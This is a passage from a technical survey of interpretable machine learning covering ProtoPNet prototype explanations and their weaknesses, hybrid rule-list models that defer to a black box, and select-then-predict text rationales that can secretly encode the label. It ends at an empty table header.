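ProtoPNet measures similarity between lists of numbers that a black box produces. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that users can understand ProtoPNet's explanations only if the network rates image patches as similar exactly when people see them as similar. They tested whether this match holds in both directions.

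First, they added noise too faint for people to notice, to make a prototype match the wrong part of a bird. In one example, a head prototype that had matched the bird's head now matched its stomach, with an even higher score. In tests on 200 correctly classified pictures, they could move at least one of the five strongest matches 99.5% of the time with ResNet-18 and 93.0% with ResNet-34. Training on deliberately altered images reduced these rates to 34.0% and 27.0%, but also lowered accuracy on ordinary pictures by about 20 percentage points.

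Faint, carefully designed noise can fool almost any neural network, so the second experiment is more worrying for everyday use. JPEG compression shrinks image files and leaves slight traces that people rarely notice. Hoffmann and colleagues compressed the training pictures of 100 of the 200 species, as might happen if the pictures came from different sources. A ProtoPNet based on ResNet-34 classified 82.1% of the test pictures correctly when they had the same pattern of compression, but only 46.1% when none were compressed.

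The pictures of the other 100 species were identical in both tests, so the whole loss came from the species with compressed training pictures, where accuracy must have fallen by roughly 70 points. The network had learned to use the compression as a clue, but its explanations showed only matching parts of birds, which looked sensible and did not reveal the problem. Compressing random pictures during training largely restored accuracy on uncompressed pictures, to 77.7%, and made the similarity scores more stable, though not completely.

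Such an explanation is incomplete because the user can't tell which property produced the match, even though the match did raise the logit. Odd matches are easy to spot in images of birds, but Hoffmann and colleagues are more concerned about medical images, where people may be using the model to learn which patterns matter.

### Evidence from outside the box

To show where a match occurred, ProtoPNet enlarges the 7×7 grid of similarity scores to the size of the image and draws a box around the highest values. The score can depend on pixels far outside the box, although the box suggests that the model compared only the pixels inside it. Brendel and Bethge's objection to maps drawn for ordinary networks therefore applies here too.

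Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023) measured the effect in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*. For each test picture, they took the prototype with the highest score and drew a box around the top 10% of its similarity map. They then searched for the changes outside the box that would lower the score most. If the score depended only on the pixels in the box, these changes would not affect it.

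They tested ProtoPNet and three later designs, all based on ResNet-34. TesNet uses a different measure of similarity, ProtoPool shares prototypes between classes, and ProtoTree arranges them in a decision tree. In the table, "box moved" is the percentage of the area covered by the old and new boxes that lies in only one of them.

| Model | Box moved | Drop in similarity | Accuracy before and after |
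|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 24.0% | 23.7% | 76.4% → 68.2% |
| ProtoPNet, retrained | 8.5% | 1.7% | 76.5% → 74.0% |
| TesNet | 16.0% | 3.4% | 81.6% → 75.8% |
| TesNet, retrained | 9.0% | 0.1% | 82.6% → 81.5% |
| ProtoPool | 31.8% | 11.2% | 80.8% → 76.0% |
| ProtoPool, retrained | 30.0% | 8.4% | 81.2% → 77.4% |
| ProtoTree | 27.7% | 6.5% | 82.5% → 70.4% |
| ProtoTree, retrained | 20.7% | 1.7% | 82.9% → 78.0% |

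ProtoPNet's highest similarity score fell by almost a quarter when a program changed only the parts of the image outside the box displayed as the explanation. This is close to a worst case, because the program searched for the most damaging changes, but it shows that the box leaves out some of what the model used.

The retrained versions use one or both of two remedies. One covers random rectangles of the training pictures with grey or noise, so that the model learns to work without the surroundings. The other runs each picture through the network a second time with everything outside the matched region hidden, and penalises any change in the similarity map. Together they greatly improved ProtoPNet without reducing its accuracy, but they barely helped ProtoPool. They can't guarantee that the surroundings have no influence, because the receptive field is as large as before.

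A ProtoPNet based on VGG-16 lost only 7.0% of its similarity score even without the remedies. Sacha and colleagues think this is probably because VGG-16 has a smaller receptive field.

### Proto-BagNets

In *This actually looks like that*, Djoumessi, Bah and colleagues (2024) replace ProtoPNet's underlying network with a BagNet, so that each similarity score depends on a single 33×33-pixel patch. Each prototype comes from a training patch of the same size. The team reports that a ResNet-50's receptive field is 427 pixels wide, which would cover most of their 496×496 images.

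The model also averages each prototype's five highest similarity scores instead of keeping only the highest, because signs of disease can appear in several places. Each prototype can contribute only to its own class. One penalty pushes weak similarity scores towards zero, and another discourages duplicate prototypes, which were common without it.

The task was to find drusen, small deposits under the retina, in cross-sectional scans of the eye. Five prototypes represented drusen and five represented healthy eyes. The test set had 250 healthy scans and 248 with drusen.

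| Model | Accuracy | Share of drusen scans detected |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 99.2% |
| BagNet | 98.8% | 97.6% |
| ProtoPNet | 99.8% | 99.6% |
| Proto-BagNet | 96.8% | 94.0% |

The team describes the performance as comparable, but Proto-BagNet missed about 15 of the 248 scans with drusen, while ProtoPNet missed one. That is a substantial loss of sensitivity on a task this easy for the other models.

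Proto-BagNet's explanations were much more precise than those of ProtoPNet, whose prototypes covered almost the whole retina. An ophthalmologist who saw only Proto-BagNet's five small disease prototypes could describe each one, for example as "soft drusen", and all five came from areas with drusen. In 40 test scans with expert markings, 84% of the patches that best matched the disease prototypes contained drusen.

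To check faithfulness, the team hid everything except the five best-matching patches for each prototype. The AUC hardly changed, rising from 0.9916 to 0.9918. This is expected, since the model calculates its answer from the scores of those patches alone. The test mainly confirms that hiding the rest did not produce new, stronger matches. When the team also hid the patches that matched one of the disease prototypes, the predicted probability of drusen in diseased eyes fell by 0.42 on average, so these matches had a large effect on the answer.

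The small receptive field shows where the evidence comes from, provided that users see the patches themselves. When Djoumessi and colleagues drew ProtoPNet's usual box on a Proto-BagNet's similarity map, the box again covered most of the retina because the matches were scattered. The design also does not show why the network treats two patches as similar. The network could still match them by brightness or image noise, as in the compression experiment.

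### Attempts to make similarity understandable

More recent work has concentrated on this second problem. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of these models, notes that a similarity score doesn't show whether colour or shape produced the match. It suggests, among other things, changing only the colour of a patch and checking whether the prototype still matches. This tests the model itself, whereas asking a vision-language model to describe the match shows only what that second model finds in the picture.

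Another approach, used in LucidPPN, is to separate colour and shape in advance. However, *OPAL* (2026) points out that LucidPPN depends on another model to find the parts of the object.

Some researchers attach prototypes to named concepts, such as "solid yellow wing". The *Locality-aware Concept Bottleneck Model* (2025) was tested on pictures in which people had marked the position of each part. At 66.5% of the marked points on birds and 84.0% on cars, at least one of the ten most similar prototypes had a concept that named the correct part. This is a fairly lenient test, since only one of the ten has to be correct. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (2026) ties each concept to pieces of images, so that people can check whether the model's version of the concept matches theirs.

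The *Engram Memory Network* (2026) instead selects stored examples that look more like the input. It scored 17% better on average than the best earlier model on two automatic measures of visual similarity, though these measures only approximate human judgment. A closer resemblance mainly makes the explanation more plausible, and does not show that the visible resemblance produced the match.

Better underlying networks have not solved the problem either. *Interpretable Image Classification via Non-parametric Part Prototype Learning* (2025) reports that a ProtoPNet built on DINOv2, a newer transformer, reached about 88% accuracy on birds, but most of its prototypes for a species matched the same body part. *This Looks Distinctly Like That* (2026) explains that prototypes tend to drift towards the most distinctive region, and adds a geometric constraint to keep them apart. This makes the explanations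 more varied, but they can still be hard to understand.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) compared six vision models and found no correlation between their performance and how well people could interpret their features. Interpretability correlated strongly with how closely a model's broad similarity judgments, such as which kinds of object belong together, agreed with people's. Agreement on fine visual detail mattered less. Developers who want understandable prototypes may therefore do better to choose an underlying network for this broad agreement than for its accuracy.

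## Rule lists that pass hard cases to a black box

In the hybrid models described so far, a neural network processes every input and a readable step then produces the answer. Another kind of hybrid model divides the inputs between two complete classifiers. A few if-then rules decide the cases they cover, and a black box decides the rest.

### Two classifiers in one model

Ferry, Laberge and Aïvodji (2023), in *Learning Hybrid Interpretable Models*, give an example trained on the COMPAS data from Broward County. It predicts whether a defendant will reoffend within two years:

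1. If the defendant has no prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no.
2. Otherwise, if the defendant has more than five prior crimes and is aged 24 to 30, predict yes.
3. Otherwise, if the defendant has one to three prior crimes and is at least 30, predict no.
4. Otherwise, use the answer of a random forest, a black box that combines many decision trees.

In general form, with b as the black box,

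f(x) = the label of the first rule that x satisfies, if there is one

f(x) = b(x), otherwise

The model's *transparency* is the share of inputs that the rules decide, which is 42.7% in this example. It doesn't measure how easy the rules are to understand, so a model with long, confusing rules could score just as high.

Suppose a lender has 1,000 applicants. The rules decide 700 of them and are wrong about 10%, while the black box decides the other 300 and is wrong about 20%. The model makes 70 + 60 = 130 errors, so its accuracy is

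1 − (0.7 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.20) = 0.87

The black box has the higher error rate here, but it also gets the harder cases. To measure how much accuracy the rules lose, the lender has to run the black box on the 700 applicants the rules decided. If it gets 63 of them wrong, the black box alone would have made 123 errors in total, and the rules lower accuracy by 0.7 percentage points.

### Choosing the rules

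Wang and Lin (2021), in *Hybrid Predictive Models*, start with a finished black box and look for rules to put in front of it. An input that satisfies any rule in a positive set gets a positive prediction. If it satisfies none of those but does satisfy a rule in a negative set, it gets a negative one. All other inputs go to the black box. The training algorithm tries to minimise

error rate + α₁ · (number of conditions in the rules) − α₂ · transparency

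With α₁ = 0.001 and α₂ = 0.1, a new three-condition rule that covers another 100 of the 1,000 applicants and causes five more errors changes the total by 0.005 + 0.003 − 0.01 = −0.002, so it is worth adding. A very large α₂ leads to a model that uses only rules, and a very large α₁ leads to one with no rules.

The search begins with no rules and repeatedly adds or removes one. To avoid getting stuck, it sometimes accepts a change that makes the result worse, but does so less often as it goes on. The search needs only the black box's predictions, so a company could keep the rest of its system secret.

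Wang and Lin also built a linear version. It predicts positive if a weighted sum of the features is high, predicts negative if the sum is low, and passes anything in between to the black box. These are their results for predicting whether someone in a US census dataset earned more than $50,000 a year. In both hybrids, the black box is AdaBoost, which combines many simple classifiers.

| Model | Transparency | Accuracy |
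|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost alone | 0% | 85.6% |
| Linear hybrid | 39.0% | 86.1% |
| Rule hybrid | 71.6% | 85.0% |
| C4.5 decision tree | 100% | 85.0% |

The decision tree had fewer than 30 endpoints, matched the rule hybrid's accuracy and gave a readable reason for every prediction. The hybrid's only advantage was that it was shorter, with just two rules.

The case for a hybrid was stronger when the models predicted delinquency from a survey about young people's exposure to violence. Two rules decided 80.0% of cases, and the hybrid was 90.6% accurate overall, compared with 90.4% for the black box alone and 88.6% for the best small tree or rule model. On two other datasets, about shopping coupons and police stops, accuracy fell steadily as transparency rose.

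### Setting a minimum transparency

Wang and Lin's α₂ rewards transparency but does not set its level. Ferry and colleagues repeated the training with identical settings and got models with very different levels of transparency.

*Interpretable Companions for Black-Box Models* (Pan, Wang and Hara, 2020) describes a method that offers more choice by letting the user decide where in a rule list the black box takes over. A list of three rules gives three hybrid models. But the available transparency levels still depended on chance. Ferry and colleagues found that in half of the runs on the COMPAS data, a user who wanted at least 50% transparency had to accept about 75%.

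Their own method, HybridCORELS, lets the user state a minimum, and the search accepts only rule lists that reach it on the training data. Transparency on new data was very close to this. HybridCORELS extends CORELS, an algorithm that Rudin helped develop for finding the best possible rule list. Apart from a tiny term that breaks ties in favour of transparency, it minimises

errors / number of examples + λ · number of rules

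The search builds lists one rule at a time and calculates the best score that any longer version of a list could reach. Suppose the first two rules misclassify 90 of 1,000 training applicants. Among the applicants they don't cover, at least ten more errors are unavoidable because people with identical records had different outcomes. If λ is 0.01, every longer list that starts with these two rules scores at least

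(90 + 10)/1,000 + 3 × 0.01 = 0.13

If the search has already found an acceptable list that scores 0.12, it can discard all those longer lists without testing them. Once it has tested or discarded every possibility, the best list found is provably optimal.

This proof applies only to the training data, the chosen λ and a prepared collection of at most 300 candidate rules. A search that runs out of time returns the best list it has found, without the proof.

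### Black box first or rules first

HybridCORELS can train the rule list and the black box in either order. If the black box comes first, the search for rules can take its errors into account and select rules that correct some of them. This order also works with an existing black box.

If the rules are learned first, the black box can specialise in the cases they don't cover. Ferry and colleagues train it on all the data but give the uncovered examples more weight, typically 2.72 times as much. In one experiment, specialisation raised the black box's accuracy on its own cases by 2.27 percentage points, though too much of it could cause overfitting. The search can no longer choose rules that correct the black box's mistakes, because the black box hasn't been trained yet. Instead, the search assumes that the black box will make only unavoidable errors, so the proof covers the whole model only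 if this is true.

The team compared both versions with the two earlier methods on the COMPAS data, the census income data and records of 203,358 people in Texas, used to predict employment. They used three kinds of black box and five random splits of each dataset. HybridCORELS did at least as well as the earlier methods, except for the rules-first version on the employment data at transparency above 85%. On the income and employment data, rules could decide about 70% of cases with no loss of accuracy compared with the black box alone.

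The table shows each method's most accurate model with a transparency between 60% and 80%, for one split of the employment data.

| Method | Rules | Transparency | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and Lin's rule sets | 2 | 64.3% | 72.8% |
| Pan and colleagues' rule list | 5 | 75.8% | 73.7% |
| HybridCORELS, rules first | 6 | 70.1% | 74.0% |
| HybridCORELS, black box first | 4 | 73.0% | 73.7% |

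The differences are small, and the main practical gain from HybridCORELS is control over transparency.

### Can a hybrid beat both of its parts?

On the COMPAS data, rules-first models with moderate transparency were more accurate on new cases than the black box alone. The three-rule example above is one of them, with an accuracy of 68.1%.

Ferry and colleagues explain this as protection against overfitting. A complex model that can assign either of two classes to each tile in a square of 36 has 2³⁶ possible versions. If a simpler model handles the middle 16 tiles and gives each block of four a single class, only 2²⁰ × 2⁴ = 2²⁴ combinations remain. With fewer candidates, a lucky fit to the training data is less likely. This helps only if the simple pattern holds in the middle.

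They also prove a bound. Let C be the transparency, M the number of training examples, and K_b and K_r the numbers of possible black boxes and rule models. Assume that some hybrid model makes no errors and that we already know which inputs its rules should cover. Leaving out terms that shrink faster as M grows, the probability that the trained model's error rate exceeds ε is at most

K_b · (C + (1 − C)e^(−ε))^M + K_r · (1 − C + C·e^(−ε))^M

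Examples that go to the rules provide no evidence about the black box, so the first term grows as C rises. The second term shrinks for the opposite reason. The bound is lowest at an intermediate transparency, which is lower for a more complex black box and higher with more training data.

However, the bound is above 1 when C is 0 or 1, and no probability can exceed 1. The theorem therefore can't show that a hybrid does better than a black box or a set of rules alone. The COMPAS experiments are better evidence, but on the other two datasets the hybrids only matched the black box.

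### Trees with leaves that defer

Schwartz, Berton and van Erven (2026), in *Partially Interpretable Decision Trees*, extend the idea to decision trees, which lead each input through a series of questions to an endpoint called a leaf. Their simplest method grows an ordinary tree and then decides which leaves should pass their inputs to the black box. A leaf defers if

black-box errors + λ · number of inputs < errors from predicting the most common label

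Suppose a leaf contains 50 training applicants and λ is 0.1. Predicting the most common label would be wrong for 12 of them, and the black box is wrong for 5. The penalized total for the black box is 5 + 0.1 × 50 = 10, which is less than 12, so the leaf passes its applicants to the black box.

Two more elaborate methods take the black box into account while building the tree. This made little difference on 15 real datasets, where accuracy averaged over all levels of transparency differed by at most 0.6 percentage points between methods. Schwartz and colleagues also show that penalizing deferral, as λ does, can miss the best model for a fixed limit on it. The loss approaches 25 percentage points in constructed data, but the average difference in their experiments was below 0.3.

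They also tested a tree on photographs of 200 bird species. A network first predicted 112 named features, and the tree either identified the species from these features or passed the photograph to a black box. At 57% transparency, the system was as accurate as one that replaced the tree with a network of about 60,000 parameters. The tree's path shows how the features led to the species, but not how the first network detected the features.

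### What a rule explains

When a rule covers an input, the rule itself makes the prediction, so there is no separate explanation that could be unfaithful. Two people whose first matching rule is the same always get the same prediction. If an auditor changes only columns that don't appear in that rule or the ones before it, the prediction stays the same. The earlier rules are part of the explanation because an input reaches the third rule only by failing the first two.

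A rule can accurately describe how the model made a prediction and still be a bad rule. For example, a 35-year-old with no prior crimes can see exactly why the model predicted no new offence, but the rule doesn't show why the age limit is 30 or whether that limit is fair.

When no rule applies to a case, the black box makes the prediction, and the only explanation is that no rule applied. Wang and Lin suggest using a post-hoc method to explain these predictions. Rudin's objection to such methods would then apply to all of them.

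### Who gets no explanation

In the COMPAS example, defendants under 24 never get an explanation. Those in their late twenties get one only if they are predicted to reoffend, and those over 30 only if they are predicted not to. In Wang and Lin's census model, both rules predict a low income, so every prediction of a high income comes from the black box.

Jabbar Zare, Aïvodji and colleagues (2026), in *When Interpretability Is Unequally Distributed*, measured how coverage differs by age, gender and race. They define the disparity as

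highest coverage of any group − lowest coverage of any group

If the rules decide 80% of older applicants' cases and 45% of younger applicants' cases, the disparity is 0.35. The team tested Wang and Lin's rule sets, Pan and colleagues' rule lists and both versions of HybridCORELS on COMPAS, income and employment data. They trained each method about 10,000 times, using resampled data and various settings, and kept only the models whose accuracy was close to the best for their level of transparency.

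Almost every combination of method and dataset produced substantial disparities. Some disparities were close to 1, meaning the rules decided nearly every case in one group and almost none in another. The gaps were usually largest at transparency between 25% and 75%, partly because the gap can't be as large when a model sends almost everyone to the rules or almost everyone to the black box. With Wang and Lin's method on the COMPAS data, the rules generally covered a smaller share of African-American defendants than of other groups.

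Jabbar Zare and colleagues also checked whether similarly accurate models explain the same people's cases. If F is the share of these models whose rules cover a person, then

arbitrariness = 1 − 2 · |F − 0.5|

This measure is 0 if the models all agree, 0.2 if 90% of them cover the person, and 1 if half do. Arbitrariness was also higher at intermediate transparency. At those levels, whether someone gets an explanation can depend on which random sample the developers used for training.

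HybridCORELS makes it fairly easy to limit the group disparity, because the search can reject any list that exceeds a chosen maximum. With a maximum of 0.05 during training, disparities on new data fell substantially, accuracy barely changed and the lists were only slightly longer. The limit had no clear effect on arbitrariness, but it often made the predictions themselves more equal.

Even when coverage is equal, the groups can receive different kinds of explained decisions. A rule list could cover half of each age group but, as in the COMPAS example, explain only unfavourable predictions to the younger group. The disparity measure doesn't account for what the model predicts, so an auditor would also need to compare coverage separately for favourable and unfavourable predictions.

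## Text classifiers that first select the words they may use

Select-then-predict classifiers give an explanation for every text, unlike hybrid rule lists, which give none for the cases they send to the black box. One network, the selector, picks a few words from the text, and a second network, the predictor, computes the answer from those words alone. The selected words are called the rationale. This is the simplest explain-then-predict design for text. It doesn't guarantee a faithful explanation, even though the predictor sees only the rationale, because the selector can pass on the answer through its choice of words.

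### A price for every word

Lei, Barzilay and Jaakkola (2016), in *Rationalizing Neural Predictions*, developed the design on beer reviews whose writers had rated each beer's look, smell and palate (how it feels in the mouth) from 0 to 5 stars. The training data contained only texts and ratings, so nobody told the selector which words to pick. A prediction takes three steps:

1. The selector reads the whole review in both directions and gives each word a probability of selection.
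2. A random draw with that probability keeps or drops the word.
3. The predictor reads the remaining words and outputs a rating, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1.

Both networks train together to lower one cost:

cost = (predicted rating − true rating)² + λ₁ · (selected words) + λ₂ · (switches)

A switch is a point where a selected word is next to an unselected one, so an unbroken run of selected words in the middle of a review has two. The penalty on switches favours phrases over scattered words.

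For a beer with five stars for its look, the rationale was "a very pleasant ruby red-amber color". With λ₁ = 0.0003 and λ₂ = 0.0006, which are within the range that Lei and colleagues used, the penalty for these six words is 6 × 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.003. Six scattered words would have twelve switches and a penalty of 0.009. Selecting all the words of an average review, about 145, would give a penalty of 0.0435, which is five times the average squared error of a network that read the full text (0.0087). The penalty therefore strongly favors short rationales.

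### Training through a yes-or-no choice

Networks normally learn by calculating how a slight change in each weight would change the loss, then moving the weights in the direction that lowers it. This calculation doesn't work when the network makes a yes-or-no choice about each word. If a small adjustment raises a word's selection probability from 0.60 to 0.61, the choice almost always stays the same and the loss doesn't change. Occasionally the choice flips and the loss jumps. The average loss over all possible selections does change smoothly, but calculating it directly for a 145-word review would mean evaluating 2¹⁴⁵ selections, more than 10⁴³.

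Lei and colleagues therefore estimate the slope of the average cost from a few random selections. They use REINFORCE, a method from reinforcement learning that makes choices more or less likely according to how well they turned out:

slope of the average cost = average of [cost(z) × slope of log p(z|x)]

Here x is the review, z is a selection and p(z|x) is the probability that the selector chooses z. Suppose the selector keeps a single word with probability p = 0.5, and the cost is 0.2 with the word and 0.6 without it. The average cost is 0.2p + 0.6(1 − p), so its slope is −0.4 and training should raise p. A draw that keeps the word gives a slope estimate of 0.2/0.5 = 0.4, and a draw that drops it gives −0.6/0.5 = −1.2. These estimates average to the correct slope of −0.4, but half of the draws have the wrong sign. With a hundred words instead of one, learning from such estimates is slow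 and noisy.

The other remedy is to replace the yes-or-no choice with something smoother. Bastings, Aziz and Titov (2019), in *Interpretable Neural Predictions with Differentiable Binary Variables*, multiply each word's representation by a number h between 0 and 1. Their method, HardKuma, has the selector output two positive numbers, a and b, for each word and combines them with a random number u between 0 and 1:

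k = (1 − (1 − u)^(1/b))^(1/a)

t = −0.1 + 1.2k

h = min(1, max(0, t))

The second line stretches the range of k slightly beyond 0 and 1, and the third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so h is often exactly 0 or exactly 1. With a = b = 0.5, for example, u = 0.1 gives h = 0 and drops the word, u = 0.9 gives h = 1 and keeps it, and u = 0.5 gives h = 0.575 and keeps it at reduced strength. All the randomness comes from u. For a given u, h changes smoothly with a and b whenever it lies between 0 and 1, so ordinary gradients work again.

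The expected number of selected words also has an exact, smooth formula. Developers can therefore set a target, such as 13% of the text, and training raises or lowers the penalty for each selected word until the model meets it. When Bastings and colleagues tried this with the sampled yes-or-no choices, training became unstable and the model sometimes selected everything. One drawback of HardKuma is that a selected word can still pass through at only partial strength after training.

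Several similar substitutes exist. *How do Decisions Emerge across Layers in Neural Models?* (2020) describes Hard Concrete, which also gives nonzero probability to exactly 0 and exactly 1. *Learn from A Rationalist* (2026) uses a "straight-through" method, in which the predictor receives a yes-or-no selection but the gradient comes from a smooth approximation of it.

### The beer-review experiment

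People had labelled each sentence in 994 reviews by the aspect it described. Lei and colleagues used these labels to measure precision, the percentage of selected words that came from sentences about the right aspect. They compared their model with an attention model and a support vector machine (SVM), a simpler classifier that used single words and pairs of words. All methods selected 13–14% of the text for the look aspect and 7% for the other two aspects.

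| Method | Look | Smell | Palate |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVM | 38.3% | 21.6% | 24.9% |
| Attention | 80.6% | 88.4% | 65.3% |
| Lei and colleagues | 96.3% | 95.1% | 80.2% |
| HardKuma | 98.1% | 96.8% | 89.8% |

These figures are impressive for models that never saw a labelled sentence, but they measure only plausibility, and the scoring is rather generous. A useless word counts as correct if it is in the right sentence, and the score does not penalise a rationale for leaving out relevant words.

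The result also depended on how the data was prepared. Reviewers who like one aspect of a beer tend to like the others, and the correlation between pairs of aspects averaged 63.5% and reached 79.1%. Lei and colleagues expected this to confuse the model, so for each aspect they trained on a subset of 80,000 to 90,000 reviews in which the ratings differed more. They left out the fourth aspect, taste, because its ratings were still too closely correlated with the overall rating even in such a subset.

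Short selections can keep most of the useful information. In a second experiment, Lei and colleagues searched a technical forum for questions similar to a given one and scored how high the truly similar questions ranked. Searching with the full body of the question scored 53.0, while searching with a rationale of about 12% of the words scored 54.6, perhaps because the bodies contained much irrelevant detail. Searching with the question's title scored 60.0.

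Selecting words lowered accuracy more when the task was to sort single sentences from film reviews into five grades of sentiment. Bastings and colleagues got 47.4% accuracy with the full text, 45.8% when HardKuma selected about 40% of it, and 42.2% with sampled choices. HardKuma mostly dropped words that people had rated as neutral.

### A comma for good reviews, a full stop for bad ones

The predictor receives only the rationale, so rewriting an unselected sentence cannot change the answer as long as the selection stays the same. But the selector also processes that sentence, so the rewrite may change the selection. The rationale therefore need not be the reason for the prediction, although *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) still describes this design as ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification.

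Suppose half of the reviews are good and half are bad, and that every review has a comma in the same place and a full stop at the end. The selector reads the whole text, then keeps only the comma if it classifies the review as good and only the full stop if it classifies it as bad. The predictor learns that a comma means "good" and a full stop means "bad". If the selector classifies every review correctly, accuracy is 100%, even though the rationale contains no evidence of whether the review is good.

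The rationale also gets a perfect sufficiency score, because the predictor is as confident as it can be with the comma alone. Training encourages this behaviour, since under the penalties above a lone comma incurs 0.0003 + 2 × 0.0006 = 0.0015, half as much as the phrase about the ruby colour. If the comma is in the right sentence, the rationale also has perfect precision.

Some misleading rationales are harder to notice than one that consists of a comma. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) gives the example of a review that says the writer's day was terrible but the film was "not great". The selector can infer from "not great" that the verdict on the film is negative, then select "terrible" because it is a stronger signal to the predictor. A reader would find this rationale reasonable, although "terrible" describes the writer's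 day.

Jacovi and Goldberg made a related objection in 2021. People who see highlighted words assume the model reached its answer because of what those words mean. Even though the predictor receives only those words, this assumption is wrong if the selector has in effect already made the decision and picks words to communicate it.

### How much a selection can hide

Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021), in *Have We Learned to Explain?*, proved that this is optimal under the joint training objective in fairly general conditions. If the input fully determines the label, there are at least as many features as classes, and the penalty grows with every feature selected, then the best solution selects at most one feature per input. The selector classifies the input itself and uses the position of that feature as a code for the class. If the label is uncertain, different combinations of features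 can encode different probabilities, and even 20 words allow 2²⁰, or about a million, combinations.

In one experiment, L2X, a method that trains a selector and predictor together, had to classify handwritten digits using one selected pixel from each 784-pixel image. It classified 96.0% of them correctly. No single pixel's value can distinguish ten digits that well, so the predictor must have been using the position of the selected pixel.

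To test this, Jethani and colleagues trained a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on images from which they had randomly removed about half of the pixels. Because the pattern of missing pixels carried no information about the digit, the evaluator had to learn from the values of the remaining pixels. Given only the single pixels that L2X selected, it identified just 11.4% of the digits correctly, about as well as guessing.

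Text models that replace unselected words with zeros can leak information in the same way. The zeros remove the words' meanings, but the predictor's input still reveals how many words the selector dropped and where they were.

Joint training can also hide a feature that determines which other features matter. For example, if a patient with chest pain has an abnormal level of troponin, a sign of heart injury, a heart scan is informative about the risk of death. If the level is normal, a chest X-ray may be more useful. A selector can read the troponin level and pass on only the appropriate image. The predictor can infer from which image it receives whether the level was abnormal, but a user would think that troponin played no part.

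Puli and colleagues give a definition that covers all these cases. Let v be the selected positions, a the values found there, and E = 1 the event that the selector chose exactly these positions. The selection hides a signal, or "encodes", if

P(y | values a at v, and E = 1) ≠ P(y | values a at v)

for a set of selections that occurs with more than zero probability. In the punctuation example, knowing that a review has a comma in the usual place leaves the probability of "good" at 0.5. Knowing that the selector kept the comma raises it to 1. The definition doesn't require anyone to judge whether the words look sensible.

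Oosterhuis, Lyu and Anand (2024), in *Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage*, derived the corresponding rule for a selector that leaks no information about the label or the unselected features. The probability of a selection may depend only on the values that the selector reveals. In their example, the label is the sum of two independent numbers, each 0 or 1.

| First number | Second number | What the predictor receives | Label |
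|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | first = 1 | 2 |
| 0 | 1 | second = 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | second = 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | nothing | 0 |

The predictor is always right, although it never receives both numbers. The first row breaks the rule because the selector reveals "first = 1" only when the second number is also 1. A selector that followed the rule would have to show both numbers to guarantee the correct sum.

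### What the mutual-information objective rewards

Behind this kind of training is an objective that researchers usually write in terms of mutual information, the amount by which one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For a label Y and a rationale R,

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R)

where H measures uncertainty in bits. The aim is to find a short rationale that makes I(Y; R) as large as possible. When a classifier trains on the usual logarithmic loss, its average loss estimates H(Y | R), so lowering the loss raises the mutual information.

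In the punctuation example, H(Y) is 1 bit because half of the reviews are good, and H(Y | R) is 0, so the comma and the full stop get the highest possible score. The formula counts all the information the rationale gives about the label, including information that comes only from which words were selected. Puli and colleagues measure this last part separately, as the mutual information between the label and the event E once the selected values are known. It is 1 bit for the punctuation selector and 0 for a selector that always keeps the same positions.

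With this objective, even an honest selector can choose words about the wrong aspect. If 80% of the beers that smell good also look good, and 80% of those that smell bad also look bad, then a phrase about the smell provides 1 − 0.722 = 0.278 bits about the look when both verdicts are equally common. The objective rewards this phrase, which is why Lei and colleagues had to choose their training reviews carefully. If the model used the smell to predict the look, the phrase would still be a faithful rationale.

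Puli and colleagues also distinguish between explaining the data and explaining a model. Words selected to explain the data should predict the true label, while words selected to explain a model should predict its output, whether or not that output is correct. The standard objective uses the true label.

The older approach is still in use. *Learn from A Rationalist*, for example, combines a prediction loss with a penalty for missing a target length.

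### Keeping the selector and predictor apart

FRESH, a method that Jain, Wiegreffe, Pinter and Wallace published in 2020, avoids joint training. Developers first train a classifier on full texts and use a post-hoc method to score the importance of each word. They then cut each text down to its highest-scoring words and train a new predictor on these extracts. The yes-or-no choice of words no longer complicates training because no gradient has to pass through it. Joint training also can't produce a code between the selector and the predictor, in which the choice of words itself signals the label.

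Even when one classifier selects the words and a new predictor is trained separately on them, the selection can accidentally reveal the class. The first classifier has read the whole text, and the words it treats as most important may depend on the class it predicts. The new predictor can learn any such pattern from the extracts. Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath (2023) showed in *Don't be fooled* that popular post-hoc methods, including LIME and SHAP, can reveal the class they are explaining and make it appear more likely than it is.

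Jethani and colleagues' 2021 remedy, REAL-X, instead trains the predictor on random selections, like the EVAL-X evaluator, and trains the selector to find features that work well with that predictor. The predictor never learns from the selector's choices, so it cannot learn a code. BASE-X is the jointly trained version of this method, which makes it the fairest comparison. On handwritten digits, where every method except L2X could choose more than one pixel, the results were as follows.

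| Method | Predictor trained on | Accuracy | Accuracy under EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| L2X | the selector's choices | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | the selector's choices | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | the selector's choices | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | random selections | 93.8% | 86.7% |

The evaluation somewhat favors REAL-X, since its predictor and the evaluator learn in the same way. As an outside check, two radiologists ranked the regions that the four methods had selected on 50 chest X-rays by how useful they were for diagnosing an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, against 2.29 for the runner-up, which is evidence that its selections are plausible. On artificial data in which one feature determined which others mattered, REAL-X always selected that feature, while the jointly trained methods did so between 24% and 62% of the time.

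This success depends on how many features the selector may use. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which a colour determined whether the label came from the upper or the lower of two animal pictures. When they allowed REAL-X only one patch, it always chose the relevant animal and left out the colour. The animal is the most useful single patch to show, but it doesn't show that the colour determined which animal was relevant.

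Puli and colleagues used the same images to compare tests of hidden signalling. Remove-and-retrain, described earlier for image networks, deletes the selected parts and checks how well a new model does with the rest. Their own score, STRIPE-X, is the EVAL-X score minus 20 times the hidden information. Higher scores are better in every column.

| What the selector keeps | Remove-and-retrain | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
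|---|---|---|---|
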